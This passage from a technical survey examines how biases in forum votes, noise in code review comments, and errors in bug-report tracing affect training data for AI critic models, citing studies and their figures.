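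Better answers also tend to rise up the page, so this analysis can't fully separate position from quality. A cleaner comparison comes from August 2009, when Stack Exchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began putting them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, found that the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, the probability was about 45% when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. Since a random order puts the older answer first half the time, its chance in second place must have been about 25%, a drop of nearly half from first place.

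The researchers also paid online workers to choose the best answers to questions about English. They shuffled the answers, and showed some workers invented scores with the answers sorted to match. With invented scores, 68% of choices from lists of eight fell in the top half, and 58% of workers given two answers chose the top one. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Without scores, workers still favoured the top of a list of eight, but when given only two answers they preferred the second, which the researchers could not explain.

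With two answers, the workers' choices split almost exactly as real votes do on Stack Exchange, even though the order the workers saw did not reflect quality, as the real order presumably does. The researchers go too far in inferring that position usually matters more than quality, because two different causes can produce the same split. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, which suggests that quality played some part. Averaged over all positions, the workers also favoured similar answers with and without scores (correlations of 0.67 and 0.80), so the text clearly influenced their choices.

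An answer also attracts votes once the asker accepts it. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the text was the same. Anthropic's scoring formula, which adds a point for acceptance to a score based on upvotes, therefore partly counts the same judgement twice. Askers also appeared to rely on page order more than voters did. Both results support treating acceptance as just one extra vote, as *WorldPM* does.

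A comment's visibility can carry over into other AI products. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) collected 30,000 responses from Reddit's AI search tool, which quotes and links to comments, and found that the tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. If readers follow those links and vote, the tool could increase these comments' lead in votes, which would then appear in new datasets.

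### Separating early votes from quality

An answer with many early votes usually receives many later ones. The early votes may have attracted the later ones, or the answer may have been good enough to earn both. Ordinary regression, which fits a line through the two vote counts, can't distinguish these explanations because the data contain no measure of quality. Its estimate of the effect of early votes therefore includes some of the effect of quality.

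Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, use education and earnings to explain the problem. Graduates earn more, but people with more ability may be more likely both to graduate and to earn well. Economists therefore look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects schooling but has no other connection to earnings, such as living near a college. If people who live near a college get more schooling and also earn more, the extra earnings should come from the schooling.

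For votes, the instruments were how soon an answer followed the question and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. Suppose answers posted first receive, on average, 4 more early votes and 2 more later votes than answers posted second. If posting order affects later votes only through early votes, each early vote adds half a later vote on average. The actual calculation estimates the effects of early votes and page position together. It first predicts both from the instruments, then uses the predictions in place of the real values to explain later votes.

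Dev and colleagues applied this method to the English, mathematics and Super User (computing) sites on Stack Exchange. They counted the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early. A larger number in the table means a stronger estimated effect on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instruments |
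|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Mathematics | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

The estimated effect of early votes falls by roughly half on every site. This is encouraging for anyone mining votes, because it suggests that much of what looked like herding was good answers earning votes both early and late. The estimated effect of position almost doubles on the English site but barely changes on the mathematics site.

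The position figures need some caution. In the paper's worked example, position 1 is the top of the page, so a positive number would mean that lower answers gain more votes. The researchers interpret it the other way, presumably because the regression reverses the numbering. All the estimates also assume that posting order has no other link to later votes. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, expert users tend to answer first, so early answers may be better. Dev and colleagues adjust for the author's reputation but acknowledge it is an imperfect measure of expertise. Their results also differ from the 2018 experiment, where invented scores had no measurable effect beyond position, but that experiment always sorted answers by score, so it was poorly suited to separating the effects of score and position.

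### The author's reputation

Stack Exchange displays authors' reputation points and badges beside their answers. Skilled authors earn more of both, so their answers would receive more votes even if voters ignored them. To separate the effect of reputation from that of skill, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered as an instrument for reputation, because answering a popular question can earn an author reputation without making them any better at answering.

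Reputation points had only a small effect on votes, but gold badges had a substantial one, 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary regression estimate. The badge effect was about twice as large on the English site as on the mathematics site. Early votes also had a weaker effect on the mathematics site, and these two differences may help explain why *WorldPM* could train a good general critic on mathematics votes alone.

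The size of the badge effect is uncertain. The researchers rejected the number of answers an author had written as an instrument because practice might improve an author's skill. But their popularity measures are totals over all the questions an author has answered, so they also grow with every answer. On the mathematics site, the estimate for gold badges ranges from 0.153 to 0.234 depending on which popularity measure is used. These estimates are all well above the 0.086 from ordinary regression, so the evidence for some badge effect is better than the evidence for any particular size.

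A critic that sees only text can't reward badges directly, but it can reward the habits of people who have them, such as tidy formatting or the site's preferred tone. Some of these habits make answers better, while others only mark the author as a regular. A developer could reduce the problem by using the public Stack Exchange archive to pair answers whose authors had similar badges at the time.

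### Time of posting

Early comments have longer to collect votes and fewer competing comments at first. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) studied 3.16 million Reddit comments on posts about mental health. The researchers simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and choose at random among the comments posted so far. Early comments had an advantage in the simulation, but a larger one in the real data. The researchers think early comments also benefit from a higher place on the page. Another possible reason is that most readers arrive while a post is new, not at a steady rate as in the simulation.

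GPT-4 rated every comment on seven qualities, such as relevance, empathy and practical advice, and gave comments from the first half hour lower ratings than those from the next half hour. Across all comments, the correlation between vote rank and average rating had a magnitude of only 0.08, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. GPT-4's ratings are a debatable standard, though, because a one-line reply that solves the problem could deserve its votes and still score poorly for empathy.

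The top tenth of comments by votes received lower ratings than the next tenth. This reversal disappeared when Ye and colleagues broke ties at random instead of placing the older comment first, so it is weak evidence that the most popular comments are worse. The reversal also would not affect mined pairs, because tied comments can't form a labelled pair.

If hurried answers win votes because they arrive first, a critic may learn to prefer them. The Stanford dataset includes only pairs in which the higher-voted comment was posted later, which removes the pairs most likely to teach this preference.

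### Who votes

Votes come from a self-selected minority. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that 90% of a site's users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% post new material. On Stack Exchange, people need 15 reputation points before they can vote, which they typically earn by posting things that others upvote. Existing voters therefore help choose new ones, which could preserve a community's tastes.

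Many voters also judge with little information. Dev and colleagues cite research showing that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. In another study they cite, players of the game GuessTheKarma chose between pairs of images without seeing votes, and Reddit scores did not predict their choices very well. Herding on Reddit could explain the mismatch, but the players may also have had different tastes from Reddit's voters.

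Voters' lack of expertise is a bigger concern for critics that check facts. Most voters on r/legaladvice can probably tell whether an answer is clear and confident, but not whether it is right about the law. If they reward confidence, a critic trained on their votes will too. Paying experts to judge would reduce this problem, although experts also disagree.

### What can pairing rules reduce?

Rules for choosing pairs can help only with distortions that differ between the two answers and leave a record in the data.

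| Distortion | What a critic may learn to reward | Pairing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Votes already shown, position | Whatever pleases the first readers | Later answer must win (partial help) |
| Author's reputation | Habits of established members | Match authors by badges (no dataset above does this) |
| Time of posting | Signs of a hurried answer | Later answer must win |
| Length | Longer answers | Balance wins between longer and shorter answers |
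| Who votes | The voters' tastes and blind spots | None |

The time rule also partly helps with position and herding, because a later answer usually starts lower on the page and with fewer votes than the earlier one. But a late answer can still benefit from a lucky first upvote.

No rule for choosing pairs of answers can correct for who votes, because the same community judged both answers in each pair. Combining forums might help if their members had different biases, but not if they all favoured confident answers. To correct for a shared bias, a developer would need verdicts from a different group of people or a check against answers known to be correct.

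### Length and the cost of correcting for it

Unlike the other distortions, length is visible in the text itself, so a critic can learn it directly. In *LitBench*, the longer story won about 65% of pairs before balancing. In the Stack Exchange analysis by Burghardt and colleagues, voters favoured answers that made up a large share of the words on the page, but an answer's word count itself had a slightly negative association with votes. An answer seems to benefit from being longer than its rivals, perhaps because it catches the eye.

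Longer answers may also contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. But it preferred the original response to a version that repeated it three times. If length alone had driven GPT-4's choices, the repeated version would have won. Human voters may behave differently, but the result shows why it is risky to treat the whole advantage of longer answers as bias.

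Suppose the longer story in a pair deserves to win 60% of the time, but voters choose it 65% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, being longer should then add 0.41 points to a story's score, but the votes imply 0.62, which is 0.21 too high. Balancing the pairs so that longer stories win exactly half the time sets the value to zero, which is 0.41 too low. Nobody knows how often longer stories deserve to win in real data, so a developer can't tell whether balancing has made the labels better or worse.

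Developers can also correct for length after training the critic. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's score and used the result to train a small Llama model. At the highest setting, a response 50 tokens longer than another needed a score 4 points higher before the penalty to tie with it. The penalty had the intended effect on length, but other things changed too.

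| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

After training with a length penalty, the model was more confident but got more questions wrong. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty probably discouraged the model from expressing doubt because doing so takes extra words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have thought the penalty had worked. The reward model was not trained specifically on forum votes, but developers would have the same reason to penalise length if a vote-trained critic favoured it.

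Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction from 2025 that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. It worked much less well among responses to the same prompt, which are what a critic has to choose between. Four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On mathematics problems, the same four favoured longer responses more strongly than before. When the corrected models picked the best of several responses to the general instructions, quality fell in two cases and improved in two others. In mathematics, one model's picks became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

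A second correction, from 2026, did better, improving results for four of the five reward models. However, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. None measured how confident a model's responses were after training with the corrected reward.

A penalty on length could also favour flattery. When eight models responded to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, the Llama experiment found no significant increase in flattery.

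Balancing a vote dataset for length could shift a critic's preferences in the same way. Testing the critic on other length-balanced votes might not reveal the shift. To detect it, a developer would need to have the critic choose among new responses, or use it to train a model, and then measure the confidence, flattery and accuracy of the resulting responses as well as their length.

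## What can a critic learn from code review comments?

Code review comments can contain the reasons that forum votes lack, because a reviewer attaches each comment to particular lines of code and the programmer often changes those lines in response. But many comments are questions, thanks or fragments of a longer conversation, and much of the research on this data is about how to deal with them.

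### From pull request to training example

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. GitHub displays the change as hunks, which are short blocks of code with minus signs beside deleted lines and plus signs beside added ones. A reviewer comments on a hunk, the author may submit a revised version, and after one or more rounds the project's maintainers accept or reject the request.

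A mining program joins each comment to its hunk to make a training pair. In one pair from Li and colleagues' dataset, a method that should return a list of finished jobs returns `null` (no value). The reviewer wrote, "I think we should return an empty list instead of null here." If a later version changes the commented lines, the program adds the new code to make a triplet.

Most later work uses the CodeReviewer dataset. It starts from the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects in each of nine programming languages and keeps those with a suitable licence and at least 1,500 pull requests. It excludes comments that authors made on their own changes, and keeps only the earliest comment on each hunk. After further cleaning, about 118,000 hunk-comment pairs remained for training a model to write comments, with another 10,000 for testing. The test pairs come from different projects, so a model can't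 do well just by memorising one project's habits.

Li and colleagues also trained CodeReviewer, a model with 223 million parameters. They started from CodeT5, a general model for code, and pretrained it further on millions of code changes, with and without comments. On a test where guessing would score 50%, CodeReviewer correctly predicted whether a change had drawn a comment 73.9% of the time, compared with 67.1% for CodeT5 without the extra pretraining. Programmers rated CodeReviewer's comments 3.60 out of 5 for information and 3.20 for relevance, compared with 3.03 and 2.40 for CodeT5's. For the method that returned `null`, CodeReviewer wrote "return empty list instead?", while CodeT5 wrote "I don't think this class belongs here."

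### Mostly routine requests

Reviewers comment far more on code structure than on bugs. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, used a Llama 3.1 model to label 176,613 comments from the dataset. About 80% concerned refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 19% concerned bugs, though a comment could have both labels. Bugs that reviewers missed leave no comment and appear only in defects reported after release.

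In *Code Review Automation* (2024), Tufano, Dabić and colleagues examined which reviewer comments three systems, including CodeReviewer, could reproduce. The systems did well on requests that recur in many projects, such as renaming a variable or replacing an operator. One of them, CommentFinder, reuses the comment attached to the most similar code in its training data, and this was enough to get every request about adding or removing an exception (an error signal) right. The systems mostly failed when the reviewer wanted the author to move code elsewhere, add a logging statement or improve performance. These requests depend on the rest of the program, and each system saw only one method or hunk. The comments they reproduced had a median length of 6 words, against 14 for those they missed.

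These systems are tiny by current standards. A modern critic can read a whole project, so it could learn more from the same comments if the training examples included the surrounding code.

Checking whether a critic reproduces the reviewer's comment is also a questionable way to test it. Tufano and colleagues gave ChatGPT 150 code changes, and it raised the human reviewer's point in only 19 cases, although most of its other remarks were meaningful. A change may have several faults, but the dataset keeps only one comment per hunk. A mined comment is evidence that one criticism was worth making, but it doesn't show that a different criticism is wrong.

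### Comments that can't teach

In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros and colleagues drew a random sample of 383 pairs from the CodeReviewer training data. They judged that 184 of them (48%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points) could not teach useful criticism from the code change alone.

In the largest group, 98 pairs, the comments didn't ask for any action. More than half of these comments were questions. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives the example "Why do we have this flag?" This may be a polite way of saying the flag is unnecessary, but a reader can't tell from the comment alone.

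In another 61 pairs, the comment depended on missing context. Tufano and colleagues quote a reviewer who wanted the author to use a component called `keyService`, because it stores keys temporarily and avoids repeated downloads. This is good advice, but a model that has never seen `keyService` can only learn to guess at it. The developers left out this context when they mined the data, so they could make some of these pairs usable by adding the rest of the file or the earlier discussion.

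The remaining 25 comments were ambiguous. Ben Sghaier and colleagues quote the comment "Need some edit here?", in which the reviewer doesn't say which edit, or even whether they are sure the code needs one.

Earlier studies reported lower figures.

| Study | Data | Examples inspected | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Test data for three systems | 2,291 | 25% |
| Tufano and colleagues | CodeReviewer's share of these, comment writing only | 412 | 32% |
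| Liu and colleagues | CodeReviewer training data | 270 | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | CodeReviewer test data | 371 | 40% |
| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | CodeReviewer training data | 383 | 48% |

The 2026 paper attributes an estimate of 38% to Tufano and colleagues and one of 25% to Liu and colleagues, so it appears to have swapped them. (Liu and colleagues' combined test labels do come to 38%.)

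Much of the difference between 36% and 48% probably comes from the definitions. Liu and colleagues asked whether a comment clearly requested an improvement, and did not list missing context as a reason to reject it. Without the 61 pairs that lacked context, the 2026 figure would fall to 32%. Comments are also difficult to judge. On the first 50, two members of Liu's team reached an agreement score of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and raised it to 0.83 only after a discussion.

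None of these studies systematically checked whether the reviewers were right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a comment they call valid may be technically mistaken, and that checking would require someone who knows the project. The share of comments that are both usable and correct must therefore be lower than the figures in the table.

### Filtering with a language model

Hand-checking 118,000 comments is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried using language models as filters. A filter's precision is the share of the comments it keeps that are valid, and its recall is the share of all valid comments that it keeps. F1 combines the two:

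$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Centellas-Claros and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on both sets of hand-labelled comments. In the best set-ups, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 between 0.58 and 0.71 on valid comments, where random labelling scored 0.53 to 0.55. Random labelling is a weak baseline, though, and a filter that keeps every comment scores higher.

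| Labelled data | Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's 270 comments | Keep everything | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Liu's 270 comments | GPT-3.5, Liu's test | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Liu's 270 comments | Llama 3, Liu's test | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The 383 pairs from 2026 | Keep everything | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| The 383 pairs from 2026 | GPT-3.5, highest F1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

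F1 is the wrong measure for a developer who has more comments than they need and is willing to lose some good ones if a larger share of the rest are valid. GPT-3.5 is useful to that developer because it raised the valid share from 64% to 85% in one set and from 52% to 71% in the other. A filter can also be too strict. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini kept only 16 of Liu's 270 comments, though all 16 were valid.

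Adding the 2026 list of causes to the instructions made little difference. Giving the filter the code as well as the comment didn't help much either, and often lowered precision. This suggests the filters were reacting to wording. Liu and colleagues noticed that the filters often approved questions containing technical terms, such as one asking why an earlier version hadn't set a particular option. The models in these tests are far behind those of late 2026, so newer ones may filter better, but they still can't supply missing context.

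Even so, filtering improved the critic. GPT-3.5 cut the 117,739 training pairs to 39,625 for about 50 dollars, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeReviewer on the remaining pairs. They measured its comments with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a comment's short word sequences match those in a human's comment. On valid test comments, the score rose from 6.17 to 6.97. Training on a random selection of the same size gave 6.20, so the gain came from which comments the filter kept.

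BLEU scores this low are weak evidence about quality, because two reviewers can make the same point in different words. The human ratings are more persuasive. On 100 code changes, the average rating rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5 for information and from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3 for relevance. One change introduced a variable called `$prev_ref` in a project with a different naming style. The original model generated the comment "What is the purpose of this line?" The model trained on filtered comments generated "Please rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`", which was what the human reviewer wanted.

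Filtering also made up for most of the advantage of training on far more comments. CodeT5, fine-tuned on the 39,625 filtered comments, scored 5.67 on the full test set, compared with 5.73 for CodeReviewer, which was pretrained on about 2.5 million comments and fine-tuned on the unfiltered set.

The raters didn't assess whether the comments were correct. A critic trained only on firm requests may make firm requests about code that is fine, and raters would still score it well for being specific.

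### Rewriting the comments

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced CuREV, a version of the dataset made by rewriting comments with a language model instead of only filtering them out. Llama 3.1 first scored every comment, and the researchers removed 5,895 that it rated irrelevant, such as "This is gross". The model then rewrote the other 170,718 to be clear, concise and polite, with instructions to preserve their meaning.

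The rewriting made the comments repetitive, and 74% of those in CuREV begin with "Consider". Ben Sghaier and colleagues therefore built CuREV+, which keeps 92,894 comments as their reviewers wrote them and uses a model to rewrite only the 77,824 that scored poorly. The prompt for each rewrite also includes ten good human comments, chosen at random, as a guide to style. Only 6% of the comments in CuREV+ begin with "Consider", and a measure of repetition across comments falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

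The researchers compared the three versions on the same 20,000 reviews, using a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters.

| | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing comments (BLEU) | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
| Editing code: similarity to the human edit (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Editing code: exact matches out of 20,000 | 408 | 445 | 463 |

The first row is weak evidence of a better critic. The researchers appear to have scored each model against comments from its own version of the data, so the model trained on CuREV gets credit for starting comments with "Consider". They acknowledge that this repeated opening may inflate the score. The score may also be higher just because rewritten comments are easier to predict.

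The editing test is fairer because all three columns use the same human edit as the target. The DeepSeek model, with no further training, received the code and one version of the comment and had to make the change. Exact matches rose only from 2.0% to 2.3%, but similarity improved more, so the rewritten comments were probably easier to follow.

The rewriting model sometimes changed what the reviewer said. One reviewer swore about the project's ID system and asked whether an invalid ID should be −1 or 0. The CuREV version recommends 0, citing "standard error handling conventions", and the CuREV+ version suggests replacing both with a more explicit value or an exception. The reviewer hadn't recommended any of these. Another reviewer said only that a change looked incorrect and asked for a second check. CuREV's version names a specific argument as the likely mistake, which the model must have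 inferred from the code. By Llama's own labels, the share of comments that prescribe an action rose from 63% to 90% in CuREV, though the researchers may have counted overlapping labels differently in the two datasets.

A comment still expresses the reviewer's judgment after a model removes an insult or fixes the grammar. But when the model turns a question into a recommendation, all that remains from the human is that a reviewer found something to query at that line. The rest is Llama's opinion, which a developer could get without mining review comments. CuREV+ is safer because it leaves more than half of the comments unchanged, but its selection is also questionable. It kept "Why was this change made?" as a high-quality comment, though this is noise by Liu and colleagues' definition.

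Comparing each rewrite with the author's later edit would catch some of these problems. For example, if the ID code's author later switched to an exception, that would be some evidence for the CuREV+ version.

### Did the author act on the comment?

A later edit can suggest that the code's author accepted a review comment, but an edit to the same lines isn't always a response to the comment. Tufano and colleagues checked 514 Java triplets from the CodeReviewer test data and found that in 49 of them, about 10%, the code's author had changed the code without addressing the comment. Their sample overrepresented edits that a model had predicted exactly, so the rate in the full test set may be somewhat higher.

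A stricter method is to read the edit. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes* (2025) used language models to judge whether later changes to a file addressed a comment, and had enough data to analyse 4,189 comments by four AI review tools. A missing edit is harder to interpret, because the code's author may have fixed the problem in another file, persuaded the reviewer that the code was right, or run out of time.

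Developers can use this second verdict to choose training data. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) selects comments that identify a problem and trigger a fix, and fine-tunes Llama models on them. It then uses the rejected comments as examples of what not to write. Fine-tuning on the selected comments made the models significantly better at producing such comments, and adding the negative examples improved them slightly more.

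Training can also use the edit directly. In *Improving the Learning of Code Review Successive Tasks with Cross-Task Knowledge Distillation* (2024), one model writes a comment, and a second model uses it to try to reproduce the human author's edit. The second model's error counts towards the first model's loss, so a comment that leads to the right edit lowers that loss, however it is worded. This would help with a question such as "Why do we have this flag?" If the author responded by deleting the flag, training would favour a comment that leads to its deletion.

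Another approach judges a comment by who wrote it. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes training methods that use a reviewer's past work as a sign of comment quality. For critics trained on forum data, an author's standing can be misleading because it can attract votes the answer hasn't earned. Experience is probably a better guide in code review because reviewers aren't competing for votes, but experienced reviewers may write tersely for colleagues who share their knowledge.

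Training a critic on comments that authors acted on could teach it to make small requests, which already dominate the data. Authors can more easily act on a request to rename a variable, which takes seconds, than on one to redesign a component, which may take weeks.

### Critics in use

*Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) tested critics on industrial C# projects. A fine-tuned CodeReviewer recognised which changes needed a comment almost as well as human reviewers did. So did SonarQube, a conventional tool that checks code against fixed rules, but its performance varied more across different kinds of problem. Humans wrote more informative and relevant comments than any of the models, but they typically took more than five minutes per pull request, while the models generally took less than one. Fine-tuning raised one model's BLEU score but made its explanations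 worse, which is another reason to distrust gains in BLEU.

Companies have also deployed models that act on criticism, the skill learned from triplets. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool that drafts the fix a reviewer has asked for. Meta ran trials to make sure these suggestions didn't slow reviews down.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports that programmers at Google resolve an estimated 40% of the comments from AutoCommenter, a tool that flags code that breaks the company's written guidelines. This shows that programmers act on a machine's criticism fairly often, but it is weak evidence for mining rules from past reviews, because people wrote AutoCommenter's guidelines deliberately. The paper also warns that even when a critic does learn from past reviews, an edit after a comment shows only that the programmer responded,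 not that the critic conveyed what the original reviewers meant.

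## How reliable are bug reports, and can planted bugs replace them?

When a fault gets past code review, a user may later report it, and a programmer may then fix it. Bug reports can therefore teach a critic about faults that reviewers overlook. But tracing a report to the faulty code takes several automatic steps, and each step adds errors. The labels on the reports are also unreliable, because a third or more of the reports filed as bugs don't describe one. Developers can avoid these problems by planting bugs, but planted bugs may be unlike natural ones.

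### From a report to the faulty line

Programmers save their work as commits, each recording a change to the code and a short message. Reports go into an issue tracker, which gives each one a number and a type, such as "bug" or "improvement". The standard method for connecting reports to commits is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug and looks for the commit that introduced the bug.

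Suppose the reviewer of the wallpaper app had missed the misplaced null check. The line might then have this history:

| Date | Event | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Commit A adds the line | `if (progressDialog.isShowing() && progressDialog != null)` |
| 10 April | Commit B renames the variable | `if (dialog.isShowing() && dialog != null)` |
| 20 April | A user reports a crash (report 412) | No change |
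| 22 April | Commit C, "Fix #412", swaps the conditions | `if (dialog != null && dialog.isShowing())` |

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, describe how the algorithm works backwards from the fix:

1. SZZ finds the number 412 in the message of commit C and looks up that report. It then makes four checks: whether anyone has marked the report as fixed, whether the commit's author is the person assigned to it, whether the message contains the report's title or description, and whether the report has one of the changed files attached. Two successful checks confirm the link. One is enough if the message also contains a word such as "fix".
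2. It compares commit C with the previous version and lists the lines that changed.
3. It looks up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines, using a tool called "blame" in Git, the system that stores the project's history.

Here SZZ returns commit B, which only renamed a variable, although commit A introduced the fault. If B had come after the report, SZZ would have treated it as suspect, because a change can't cause a crash that someone has already reported. It would then have discarded B and returned no commit, unless B was part of another fix or had introduced a different bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which tested the algorithm on the Linux kernel, uses the term "ghost" for commits that SZZ can't find because its own filters remove them. SZZ also has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing null check.

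A correct trace would yield the same kinds of training example as a code review: code known to be faulty from A until C, a corrected line that is better than the old one, and a written criticism of the program in the report. However, a critic needs to name the fault, and a user who writes "the app crashes when I change the wallpaper" describes only a symptom. The programmer's message on the fixing commit may come closer to naming the fault, if it contains more than a reference such as "Fix #412".

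### Where the links fail

Herbold and colleagues measured the first link, from report to fix, in 38 Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. In the median project, SZZ found 85.4% of the correct links and added another 12.3% that were wrong. It adds wrong links because any number in a commit message might match a report. In the Nutch project, report number 1 is a test entry, so SZZ can mistake a commit for a bug fix just because its message contains a 1. In another project, references to pull requests produced more than four wrong links for every correct one. Searching for the full identifier, such as "NUTCH-683", largely solves this problem. It found 99.7% of the correct links and added only 1.7% that were wrong.

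Some projects have no usable bug tracker, so researchers search commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug" to find bug fixes. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (König, Goldenits and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 34 Java projects with hand-checked reports. Keywords found only 39% of the fixes, with a precision of 44%. Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model that read both the message and the code change, found 72–75% with a precision of 57–59%. The true precision is probably higher for both methods, because fixes with no linked bug report are labelled as non-fixes in the data.

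Another model in the same study, CodeGemma, labelled almost every commit as a fix. It had the best F1, above 0.98, on three datasets that contained only fixes, but its F1 was only about 0.4 on the Java projects, which also contain other commits. Similarly, testing a critic only on buggy code can't show whether it flags everything.

The next step is to identify the faulty files from the fix. Programmers often tidy up other code while fixing a bug, and Herbold and colleagues cite a manual check in which about 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits weren't part of the fix. Many of these only added code, which SZZ ignores. Herbold and colleagues estimate that the rest, which included changes to tests and comments, would still cause SZZ to wrongly mark about 34% of the files in such commits as defective.

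The link to the commit that introduced the fault is the hardest to check, because outside researchers may not understand the code well enough. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) avoids this problem by collecting fixes in which the programmer names the commit that caused the bug. Herbold and colleagues found 20 similar cases in their own data, and an improved version of SZZ identified the right commit in 16. In the other four, it stopped at a later change to the same code, as in the wallpaper example. Half of the 20 bugs had lasted five days or less, which left little time for such changes, so SZZ probably does worse on longer-lasting bugs.

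Real histories also combine several difficulties, which makes it hard to tell why a tool failed. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 279 artificial Git histories that have known answers. It also compares each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always choosing the second commit.

Many datasets omit this last link. They mark a file in a program's published release as defective if a bug from the following six months led to a change in that file. This method misses bugs that take longer to surface and includes bugs that programmers introduced after the release. Herbold and colleagues compared it with the most careful labels they could produce. For every file it correctly marked as defective, it wrongly marked about one other and missed two.

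### Reports that don't describe bugs

Better tracing can't help if the report wasn't about a bug. In an earlier study of more than 7,000 reports, Herzig and colleagues found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests. Herbold and colleagues then checked all 11,295 reports in their 38 projects that were filed as bugs and linked to a commit. Two researchers judged each report independently, and a panel of three settled disagreements. In the median project, 42.3% of the reports weren't bugs. Most of these asked for improvements, and the rest concerned documentation, tests or other matters. The researchers kept the "bug" label whenever they were in doubt, so the true figure may be higher.

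The opposite mistake was rare. Only about 1.3% of 1,833 sampled reports filed under other types described bugs, so the errors are systematically biased toward labeling reports as bugs.

These errors add to those from linking. In the median project, SZZ found 86.9% of the true bug-fixing commits and added false ones amounting to 81.1% of the true total. The share of its "fixes" that really were fixes is therefore roughly

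$$\frac{86.9}{86.9 + 81.1} \approx 0.52$$

Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, found the same problem in five benchmarks for bug localisation, the task of finding the file responsible for a reported bug. The benchmarks contain more than 55,000 reports in total.

| Benchmark | Year | Reports | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou et al. | 2012 | 3,479 | 44.0% |
| Ye et al. | 2015 | 22,747 | 34.6% |
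| Bench4BL | 2018 | 10,019 | 30.7% |
| GHRB | 2024 | 131 | 29.0% |
| BeetleBox | 2025 | 19,146 | 35.8% |

The average across the five is 34.82%. Herbold and colleagues needed about 600 hours to check their reports by hand, so Asad and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which cost about 0.03 cents per report. The model agreed with human judges on about 93% of a sample of 382.

One report filed as a bug is about a misspelling of "Transaction" as "Trasaction" in parts of the code. The program works, but someone should still correct the spelling. Herzig and colleagues argue that programmers have little reason to care whether such a report counts as a bug, since they will deal with it either way. The label is wrong only for someone using it to find malfunctioning code. A critic trained on these labels would learn to predict what people wanted changed. That may be useful in a general reviewer, but it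 would cause false alarms in a critic meant to catch malfunctions.

### Wrong labels in tests and in training

Asad and colleagues ran six bug localisation methods on the benchmark by Ye et al., once with all the test reports and once with only those describing real bugs. Each method ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain the reported bug. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is the average across reports of 1 divided by the position of the first correct file. If that file comes first for one report, second for another and tenth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53.

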